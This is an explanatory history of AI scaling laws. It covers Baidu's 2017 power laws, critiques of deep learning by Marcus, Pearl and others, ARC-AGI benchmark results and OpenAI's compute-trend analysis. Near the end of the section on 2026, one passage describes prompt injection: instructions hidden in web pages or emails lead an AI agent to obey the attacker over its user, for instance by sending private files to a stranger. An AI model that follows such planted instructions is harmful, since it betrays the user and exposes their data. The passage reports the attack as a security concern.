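The times are optimistic because they assume a chip with unlimited memory running close to full speed. Even so, the image and speech targets looked achievable, since about 100 chips could complete a pass in a day. Language was much harder. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* describes a plan for the word model that starts with a more efficient LSTM, which cuts the time from 84 years to about seven and a half. More realistic assumptions about the chip's memory raise it to more than 11 years. Finally, the plan divides the work among 2,048 chips, partly because the model is too large for one chip's memory. A pass then takes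 about a week, with the chips running at only 14.5% of their peak speed.

Projections of this kind had few precedents, although the paper mentions that Google researchers had said they wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. The projected language models were realistic in size, since GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than any model in the table. But GPT-3 was a Transformer, and Transformers process all the words of a training passage at once, which makes them easier to spread across many chips. The follow-up's advice to build hardware for recurrent networks soon lost much of its relevance.

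The image projection was too optimistic. Baidu projected that a network with 732 million parameters, trained on 103 million images, would reach 5% error on ImageNet. In 2021 the largest network of Zhai and colleagues had more parameters and was trained on more images, but its error was still 9.55%. Their images came from a different source, so this is not an exact test. But the projection depends on the power law continuing with no lower limit on error, which ImageNet's faulty labels alone make unlikely.

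### Reception in 2017 and 2018

Baidu Research said in its announcement that it hoped to "spark a broader conversation" about speeding up progress in deep learning. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, published one of the first responses on 25 December 2017 in his weekly newsletter, Import AI. *Why Uber is betting on evolution* (Clark, 2017) described the results as "the beginnings of a theory for deep learning" and as a further sign that compute would become as strategically important as data. Clark introduced them as rules of thumb relating model size to performance, although the main formula relates performance to dataset size.

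Others read the paper as business advice. In March 2018 Adrian Colyer called it "a really wonderful study" on his blog *The Morning Paper* and said it could affect company strategy. He wrote that a developer should find a design that suits the problem before scaling it up, much as start-ups are advised to find a product people want before they expand. He originally wrote that more data puts a developer on an "exponential path of improvement", but corrected the sentence after a reader objected that a power law gives diminishing returns. The medical AI company Aidoc drew on the post for its article *New Evidence Points to a Potentially Superior Deep Learning Project Management Strategy*, which presented the findings as guidance for managing projects.

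The Baidu researchers spoke mostly to engineers. In a talk that Georgia Tech advertised, Gregory Diamos, who led computer systems research at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, argued for data centres specialised for deep learning. Hestness presented the power laws at an industry conference in September 2018, in *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*. He added that larger models need fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy, so training time stays roughly constant as models grow. Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos studied the same relationship between model size, training time and accuracy in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 finding that larger language models learn from fewer examples was therefore not entirely new, though they measured it over a far wider range of model sizes.

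### Did Baidu discover scaling laws?

The 2017 paper's reputation grew after ChatGPT made language models famous. Diamos's biography on a podcast page from the browser company Brave says that at Baidu "he discovered Scaling Laws, motivating LLMs". In November 2024 TIME credited Baidu with showing in 2017 that more data and computing power give predictable improvements, and OpenAI with coining the term "scaling laws" in 2020.

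Both accounts need correcting. Müller and colleagues were already using the term in the mid-1990s, and Cortes and colleagues had extrapolated a power law to predict the result of a large training run in 1993. The Baidu paper also contains no formula for compute. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues claimed only that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to measure how error and model size change with data across a broad range of tasks and model designs. That claim holds up well against the earlier work. Kaplan and colleagues can claim credit for the separate laws for model size and compute, and for the rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data.

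Diamos described the discovery in a 2024 Nutanix podcast interview, *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*. By his account, it began around 2014 or 2015, when Baidu was building a speech recognition system. Jesse Engel, a materials scientist in the group, varied all the system's settings in turn, and one of the plots showed a simple relationship between accuracy, the amount of data and the size of the network. Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers and had them try to reproduce the result. After about a year, they "absolutely could not break it". He said Dario Amodei, who had worked in the group, understood the implications particularly well and applied them to GPT-2 at OpenAI.

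Diamos was recalling events from seven to ten years earlier, and parts of his account are inaccurate. He dated the paper to 2016 and described the relationship as an equation with one parameter, although even the simplest version has two, α and β. He also called it "a repeatable recipe for intelligence", a much broader claim than he and his co-authors made in 2017, when they wrote about translation errors, speech errors and the cost of collecting data.

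## Arguments that deep learning was near its limits, 2017 to 2018

In December 2017, the month Baidu published its power laws, the Google engineer François Chollet wrote that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. A power law does mean diminishing returns, but the learning curves did not measure whether networks could cope with examples unlike those in their training data, which was the main concern of deep learning's critics.

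### Marcus's ten objections

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the fullest case a month later in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). The paper listed ten objections, which fall into five groups.

The first is deep learning's need for large amounts of data. People who are told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can immediately say whether they have one. Neural networks at the time could not learn from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.

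Networks also performed poorly when conditions differed from their training. When researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle in the Atari game Breakout or put a wall in the middle of the screen, a system trained on the original game failed. Marcus expected similar trouble wherever conditions change over time. His example was Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu well from web searches until it missed the peak of the 2013 season.

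Four objections concerned reasoning: networks treated a sentence as a string of words without nested clauses, inferred little beyond what a text states, hardly used established knowledge such as Newton's laws, and could not tell causes from correlations. Marcus knew of nobody who had tried deep learning on questions such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

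The remaining objections were that networks were opaque and unreliable. Nobody could tell from a network's millions of parameters why it produced a given output, which matters in medicine or finance. Researchers had made a plastic turtle that image networks labelled as a rifle, and engineers could not guarantee how a network would behave on new data.

Marcus traced many of these problems to one cause, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers. They copied other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, giving 14 for 15, for example. The last binary digit of an even number is always zero, so the networks had learned to output zero there. Adding units and layers did not help, and training on more even numbers would not have helped either.

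This is a serious objection to drawing broad conclusions from a learning curve. Baidu's power laws predict how well a network will do on examples like those in its training data, and Marcus's networks also did well on such examples. Marcus cites neither the Baidu study nor Google's work with 300 million images, but citing them would not have answered the objection.

Nine of Marcus's ten objections include the words "thus far", so they are claims about the systems of 2018. He wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to variables. He also made the stronger claim that common-sense reasoning needs "entirely different sorts of tools" alongside deep learning.

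### Two tests of language understanding

Marcus relied on two recent experiments. In the first, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2017) tested whether networks could recombine words they had been trained on. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in a small invented language. For "jump twice", a network must output JUMP JUMP. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best recurrent network got 99.8% of the rest right.

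Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" alone and on commands such as "walk twice", but withheld every command that combined "jump" with other words. A person could work out "jump twice" from these examples. The best network got 1.2% of the withheld commands right. Networks trained on commands needing up to 22 actions got at most 20.8% right on commands needing more. Neither failure would have shown up in a learning curve measured on a random test set.

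Larger models later passed the SCAN test, but size alone was not enough. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 a prompt with 14 worked examples. When the examples showed how to split a command into shorter ones and translate those in turn, the model got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN. With ordinary step-by-step examples, it got only 16% of the long commands right. Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that even a small Transformer could learn to recombine words if they trained it on a stream of tasks in which the words' meanings kept changing.

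The other experiment, by Robin Jia and Percy Liang (2017), used SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions by picking out words from a paragraph. Jia and Liang changed a few details in each question, invented an answer to the changed question, and added the two to the paragraph as a single statement. Crowdworkers corrected the statement's grammar. One paragraph mentioned that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The added sentence said that a quarterback named Jeff Dean "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" then answered "Jeff Dean".

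The added sentences never contradicted the right answer, yet the average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell much less, from about 93% to 80%. The systems apparently searched for a sentence that resembled the question without checking that it was about the same event.

This weakness lasted longer than the SCAN failure. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems, and the accuracy of the language models they tested fell by up to 65%.

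### Rahimi's "alchemy" speech

Ali Rahimi of Google complained instead that researchers relied on tricks that worked for reasons nobody understood. Accepting an award at the NIPS conference in December 2017, he said that machine learning "has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He described an engineer whose network broke down completely after another team changed how the software rounded numbers.

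Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought demanding theory first was dangerous. He wrote that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training them would converge, even though they worked well in practice.

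The history of scaling laws fits LeCun's account, since engineers have used the laws for years without an agreed explanation. But this does not answer Rahimi's worry about safety. He wrote that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing, but that people were now building systems for uses such as health care. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes the remedies Rahimi and several colleagues proposed in 2018, including removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which matter. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post on the exchange, compared machine learning to cryptography before cryptography had a mathematical theory. None of these arguments implied that larger networks would stop improving.

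### Pearl's argument from causation

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning under uncertainty, did claim a limit that no amount of data could remove. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divided questions into three levels:

- Association: what does seeing X suggest about Y? This is the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x).
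- Intervention: what happens to Y if we do X? Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)).
- Counterfactuals: given what happened, what would Y have been if X had been different?

Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. Suppose half of all patients with a disease are severe cases, and doctors give a drug to 80% of severe cases but only 20% of mild ones:

| | Recovery, severe cases | Recovery, mild cases | Recovery in the records | Recovery if everyone were treated this way |
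|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 50% | 90% | 58% | 70% |
| No drug | 40% | 80% | 72% | 60% |

In the records, people who took the drug did worse, because most of them were severe cases. In fact the drug raises recovery by ten points. The last column comes from the formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z)·P(z)

where z is severity and the sum runs over severe and mild cases. It weights each group by its share of all patients instead of its share of those who took the drug. More records would make the 58% and 72% more precise. They would not reveal whether severity influences prescribing or the drug influences severity, and the formula gives the right answer only if severity comes first.

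Pearl concluded that human-level AI could not come from "model-blind" learning alone. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote in the Wall Street Journal that a machine could not understand cause and effect "whatever volumes of data" it analysed.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion about AI follows only if the machine is limited to passive observations. Books describe experiments and explain why things happen, so a model trained on text receives a lot of causal information second-hand. The forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* adds that a system can also learn causes by acting and observing the results. Pearl accepted the point about text in a 2023 interview with Amstat News, saying that "you can learn a lot of causal information from books". By then, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were outperforming earlier algorithms on a range of causal tasks, according to *Causal Reasoning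 and Large Language Models*.

In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl was asked what should come after curve fitting. He said he wanted a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer open scientific questions. He expected that people would first program models of reality into machines, perhaps within ten years, and that machines would later form and test their own.

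### Reinforcement learning, engineering and an AI winter

Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* in February 2018. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Irpan pointed out that one of the best Atari systems needed about 83 hours of play to reach typical human scores on games that people pick up in minutes. Results also depended heavily on the random numbers a program started with, so the same program could succeed in one run and fail in another.

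Irpan was describing the methods of 2018 and suggested that better prior knowledge might make learning much faster. In 2021 the EfficientZero system exceeded the median human score on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. Language-model developers later applied reinforcement learning to models that already had broad knowledge from pretraining, which is close to what Irpan had hoped for.

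In *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (April 2018), the Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan argued that society needed an engineering discipline for systems that combine data, computers and people, whether or not anyone built a human-like machine. He gave an example from his wife's pregnancy, when a doctor read white spots on an ultrasound scan as a sign of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the underlying statistics came from an older, lower-resolution machine, and suspected that the spots were just noise. A more capable model would not fix this problem without information about where the data came from.

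Filip Piekniewski, a researcher in computer vision and robotics, went further in *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way* (May 2018). He expected funding and interest to collapse, but did not say when. He argued that deep learning did not scale, because models had grown enormously since 2012 but their capabilities had not grown nearly as much. He also pointed to the slow progress of driverless cars and to a fatal crash involving one in Arizona that March.

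The collapse Piekniewski predicted did not come, and investment grew. He was right that driverless cars would take longer than their makers had promised. But he set too high a standard for scaling, since under a power law, a thousand times the parameters never gives a thousand times the capability. Earlier that month, Facebook's researchers had reported large gains on ImageNet from training on Instagram images.

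Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave one of the main replies to Marcus. He objected on Twitter that Marcus had largely ignored deep learning's achievements, especially in translation, where it worked better than any symbolic system. He added that networks learn internal representations as well as mappings from inputs to outputs. This was a good answer to the charge that deep learning was only for classification, but it did not address the failure on odd numbers. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compared Marcus's list with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI decades earlier.

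### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet turned the complaint about generalization into a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (November 2019). A high score on a task is poor evidence of intelligence, he argued, because developers can "buy" skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages the following over many tasks:

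generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system cannot get from the training examples alone. All three are defined using the length of the shortest computer program, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

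Chollet therefore released a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with 1,000 puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object. Each uses a different rule, so memorizing solutions should not help.

For five years, enlarging language models did little to raise their scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computation per puzzle. This is the clearest case in which success required more than a larger pretrained model.

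The test's organisers responded with harder versions. On ARC-AGI-2, the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% in December 2025, and a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers reached 54%. A year later, the winning competition entry scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

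ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so a system must discover both the rules and the goal by acting. Every leading model scored below 1% when it appeared in March 2026, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted. By December, the best scores were much higher:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
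| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%. The columns use the same model, so the gap between them comes from the surrounding software. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol from settings that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

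ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules in its own logical shorthand and used them to plan. This is close to the second stage Pearl had predicted, in which machines form and test their own models, although the games were simple.

### The objections in 2026

The objections about reasoning have held up least well. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks of points and lines, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could have copied these proofs from a training set. They also meet part of Pearl's test because they answer open questions, although mathematics needs no physical experiments. Common-sense questions like the one about the carrot had stopped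 being difficult for language models years earlier.

Marcus's advice to combine methods has held up better. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It uses a language model to write small programs, tests them on the examples and revises the answers. Frieder credits the result to many separate design and training choices. The programs are symbolic, as Marcus wanted, but a neural network writes them. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. An entry combining it with the neural system that won in 2025 reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, far below the leading language-model systems.

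Deep learning's need for data has partly moved from individual tasks to pretraining. GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition, which is Marcus's "schmister" test. But it had trained on about 300 billion tokens, while a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Under Chollet's formula, all the relevant text in that training counts against the model. Vakde still calls learning from few examples the most important problem in AI in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. His small Transformer, trained from scratch on the puzzles alone, scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reported that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch later reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, so better methods can replace some of the data.

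Opacity remains a problem, although researchers can now trace some of a model's internal steps. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Models can also still be manipulated by added text. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads it may follow those instructions instead of its user's. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate such attacks. The harm can now be greater than the wrong answers to quiz questions that Jia and Liang's added sentences produced, because an attacker can trick an agent with access to someone's email into sending private files to a stranger.

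## OpenAI's measurement of training compute, May 2018

In May 2018, the same month that Piekniewski complained that models had grown enormously for modest gains, OpenAI published a measurement of that growth. In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, rising more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law is the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, compute would have risen sevenfold over the same period.

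### What Amodei and Hernandez counted

Amodei and Hernandez attributed AI progress to better algorithms, more data and more compute. The first two are hard to track, but anyone with enough detail about a training run can measure its compute by counting operations.

OpenAI counted compute per training run because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models were. The speed of one chip is a poor guide to the compute used in a run with hundreds of chips. In 2012, few researchers could make even a dozen chips work usefully on one network. The total capacity of a data centre is also a poor guide to the compute used for any single model, since its owner may be running thousands of small experiments.

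OpenAI selected results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate. The definition of a run varied between results. For Neural Architecture Search, a Google method that looks for good network designs by trying them out, OpenAI added up the compute for all 12,800 networks the search trained. For AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind published in October 2017, much of the compute went into games the program played against itself to produce training examples.

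### Two estimates for AlexNet

The series starts with AlexNet, the image network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Amodei and Hernandez estimated its training compute in two ways.

The first method counts operations. An image network applies each parameter at many positions in the picture, so they counted the multiply-adds needed to process one image instead of counting parameters:

operations = multiply-adds per image × 2 × 3 × images × passes through the data

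The 2 and the 3 multiply to the same factor of six as in the earlier formula for language models. For AlexNet, the calculation is 0.75 billion × 6 × 1.2 million images × 90 passes, or about 4.9 × 10^17 operations. OpenAI's total is 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because it used unrounded inputs.

The second method uses the hardware. AlexNet's developers reported five to six days of training on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. Chips rarely run at their peak, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed 33% of it:

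2 cards × 1.58 × 10^12 × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17

That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, 7% above the first estimate. Such close agreement is partly luck, because the 33% was a rule of thumb from OpenAI's own experience. Other systems show a wider gap:

| System | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 petaflop/s-days | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
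| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

Amodei and Hernandez aimed for figures accurate to within a factor of two or three, and they checked most of them with the people who had trained the systems.

### From 300,000-fold to 3.4 months

A 300,000-fold rise takes log₂(300,000), or about 18.2, doublings. At 3.4 months each, they take 62 months, which matches the gap between AlexNet in autumn 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The yearly increase is 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5-fold, which OpenAI rounded to ten. AlphaGo Zero's compute works out to roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days.

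Because the scale is logarithmic, errors in single estimates have little effect on the doubling time, and less than the choice of systems does. If AlphaGo Zero's figure were three times too high or too low, the number of doublings would change by 1.6 and the doubling time would still be between about 3.1 and 3.7 months.

The post first gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Synced reported this figure the next day in *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) and compared it with 18 months for Moore's law. The same figure appears in *On AI and Compute*, a forum post that discusses responses by Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel. OpenAI's current text gives 3.4 months, and two years for Moore's law.

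In November 2019 Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the series back to 1959, starting with the perceptron, a simple neural network. (Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, had already used the trend in talks about how soon AGI might arrive.) From 1959 to 2012, compute doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. Experiments in that period grew mostly because chips improved, whereas after 2012 researchers enlarged them much faster than chips improved. The older estimates are reliable only to within a factor of ten or so, but compute rose about a hundred-million-fold over those 53 years, so errors of that size do not hide the trend. OpenAI found little sign of the field's booms and busts in the data.

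### Why training runs could grow so fast

Most of the increase in training compute came from using far more chips at once and from companies' willingness to pay for them. Chips also got faster. The GPUs in use from 2012 to 2014 had peak speeds of one to two trillion operations a second, and those in use from 2014 to 2016 had peaks of five to ten trillion. But a single GPU with a peak of ten trillion, running at 33% of that speed, would have trained AlexNet in under two days and would have needed about 1,400 years to train AlphaGo Zero. Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, also contributed to the increase.

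Money alone was not enough to increase training compute, because each step of training depends on the one before. The usual way to use more chips is to split each batch of examples among them. Each chip calculates the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes with each parameter, for its share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients and all take the same step. Keeping 32 times as many chips busy requires a batch about 32 times as large, and large batches used to produce worse networks. Alex Krizhevsky, AlexNet's main developer, had seen error rise by 1% when he increased the batch from 128 images to 1,024.

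A team at Facebook removed much of this obstacle in June 2017. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. Training took 29 hours with batches of 256 images on eight GPUs, but only one hour with batches of 8,192 on 256 GPUs, and the network was just as accurate. The larger batches reduce the number of steps in 90 passes through the data from about 450,000 to about 14,000.

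Goyal and colleagues' main trick was to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. If a network changes little over 32 small steps, the gradients at each step point in nearly the same direction, and one step 32 times as long ends up in about the same place. This assumption fails at the start of training, when the network changes quickly, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the training data. It also fails for very large batches, and accuracy dropped rapidly beyond about 8,000 images per batch.

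Akiba and Suzuki (2017) soon passed that limit. In November 2017, their *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* cut the time to 15 minutes with 1,024 GPUs and batches of about 32,000 images, after changes to the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. They considered their accuracy of 74.9% comparable to earlier results. All the runs used the same type of GPU. The 29-hour run took 232 GPU-hours, and each of the faster runs took 256. The 15-minute run therefore used about 10% more chip time than the 29-hour run but was more than a hundred times faster.

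OpenAI also credited architecture search and expert iteration, neither of which depends on batch size. Architecture search can train thousands of candidate networks separately. Expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, searches through possible moves to find better ones than the network would choose by itself, then trains the network to imitate them. Many copies of the network can play at the same time.

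### The gradient noise scale

Goyal and colleagues found their batch-size limit by trial and error. The limit also varied widely between tasks, from thousands or tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to more than a million observations for OpenAI's program that played the video game Dota 2. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, December 2018) offered a way to predict the limit from a quantity that takes little compute to measure during training.

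Each training example gives a slightly different gradient. The average over a small batch is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step much more useful. The average over a very large batch is already close to the true gradient, and doubling it again wastes computation. The crossover comes where noise and signal are about equal:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the true gradient, averaged over all possible examples, and |G|² is its squared length. Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of their variances over all parameters. For a network with two parameters, a true gradient of (3, 4), and variances of 1,000 and 1,500, the noise scale is 2,500/25, or 100 examples.

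The formula comes from asking how far a single step can lower the loss. If the step size is ε and the batch size is B, the expected loss afterwards is approximately

L − ε|G|² + ½ε²·(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The second term is the gain from moving downhill. The third is the penalty for overshooting, and noise makes it larger when the batch is small. With the best choice of ε,

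progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

B_noise equals B_simple when the loss curves equally in every direction. The loss in real networks does not, but McCandlish and colleagues found that the two values usually differ by only a small constant factor. With a noise scale of 100, a batch of 10 makes 9% of the maximum progress per step, a batch of 100 makes 50%, and a batch of 1,000 makes 91%.

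Over a whole run, this becomes a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given performance:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps training would need with enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples it would need with tiny ones. The number of steps determines how long the run takes, and the number of examples determines how much compute it uses. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, and the theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale.

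| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |

McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on a range of tasks with many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each, and fitted this curve to the results. The curve's shape matched most of the runs well. Critical batch sizes ranged from about 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to thousands or more for harder tasks. The noise scale usually predicted them to within a factor of ten. For ImageNet they measured a critical batch size of about 15,000, not far above the size at which Goyal's team began to have problems, though other groups had successfully used batches of 64,000 with newer techniques.

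The largest value, over 10 million for five-a-side Dota 2, has the weakest support. Measuring the whole curve would have cost too much, so the researchers used the Dota team's existing batch size as a lower bound. They also admitted that their derivation contained "many unfounded assumptions". The derivation concerns how fast a network learns its training data, not its generalization error.

They found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls, often tenfold or more during one run. LSTM language models of different sizes had about the same noise scale whenever their losses were equal, so larger models could use larger batches, but only because they reached lower losses. The limit on parallel training therefore rises as tasks get harder and models get better, which supported OpenAI's expectation that runs could keep growing. But training still takes a minimum number of steps, however many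 chips are used.

The 2020 scaling-law paper, which shares these three authors, used the same formula to work out how much compute each of its runs would have needed with a small, efficient batch. Its compute exponent of −0.050 is based on this adjusted compute.

### How well the trend held

Amodei and Hernandez believed the trend could last several more years, and thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. They estimated that the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They expected cost and the physics of chips to end the trend eventually.

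The compute used in the largest training runs then grew more slowly. A 3.4-month doubling time would have multiplied it by about 550 between October 2017 and GPT-3's release in May 2020. According to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, explain much of the discrepancy. OpenAI's trend rested on 15 systems. They collected 123, dating from 1952 to 2022, and fitted lines to different periods:

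| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 |

An analysis of twice as many systems found almost the same growth in training compute over the years that OpenAI studied. Amodei and Hernandez had therefore measured the trend correctly for that period, and the error came from extrapolating it to later years.

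The trend over the whole decade is slower than the trend in either of its parts because the two shorter lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10^21 operations, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. DeepMind's huge Go programs come at the end of the first period and pull its line upwards, while the second period begins with many ordinary systems.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer to describe this as two trends. Training compute for ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months throughout. From late 2015, a few companies also began training flagship models with around 100 times as much compute, and compute for these models then doubled only about every ten months. A single line through both groups up to 2017 would be too steep, because it would include the jump between the groups as well as the growth within each. They say they are not confident in the division,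 which they first made by eye, and the slower growth of the flagship models could be noise.

AlphaGo Zero affects the result whichever description is right. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough estimate that it cost $35 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3, so DeepMind may have been willing to spend more on Go than anyone then spent on anything else. For models that set a compute record between 2016 and 2022, the doubling time is 7.5 months without AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master. With them, it is 8.5 months in the paper's table and about a year in its text. An unusually large system makes a trend look steeper when it comes at the end of the data and flatter near the beginning.

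Sevilla now directs Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends. In May 2024 the group estimated that the compute of frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling every five to six months. Over ten years, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would give a 40-billion-fold increase, compared with a two-million-fold increase for a doubling time of 5.7 months.

### More capability from the same compute

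Compute is an input to training, so its growth does not measure growth in what models can do. OpenAI's post listed important results that had needed little compute. The original Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total, but it influenced later language models far more than any Go program did.

Hernandez returned to this problem in 2020 with Tom Brown, another OpenAI researcher. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they calculated how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, EfficientNet-B0 needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, with 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, faster than Moore's law cut the cost of computation. Hernandez and Brown attributed the gains to design changes including sparser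 connections, better ways of keeping signals stable between layers, and more suitable network sizes.

The exact figure depends on when AlexNet's training is counted as finished. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Other tasks showed faster progress over shorter periods. The Transformer matched a 2014 translation system three years later with 61 times less compute, and DeepMind's AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute. AlphaGo Zero's place at the top of OpenAI's chart therefore partly reflected inefficiency. If the chart had ended with a run an eighth as large, the doubling time would have been about four months.

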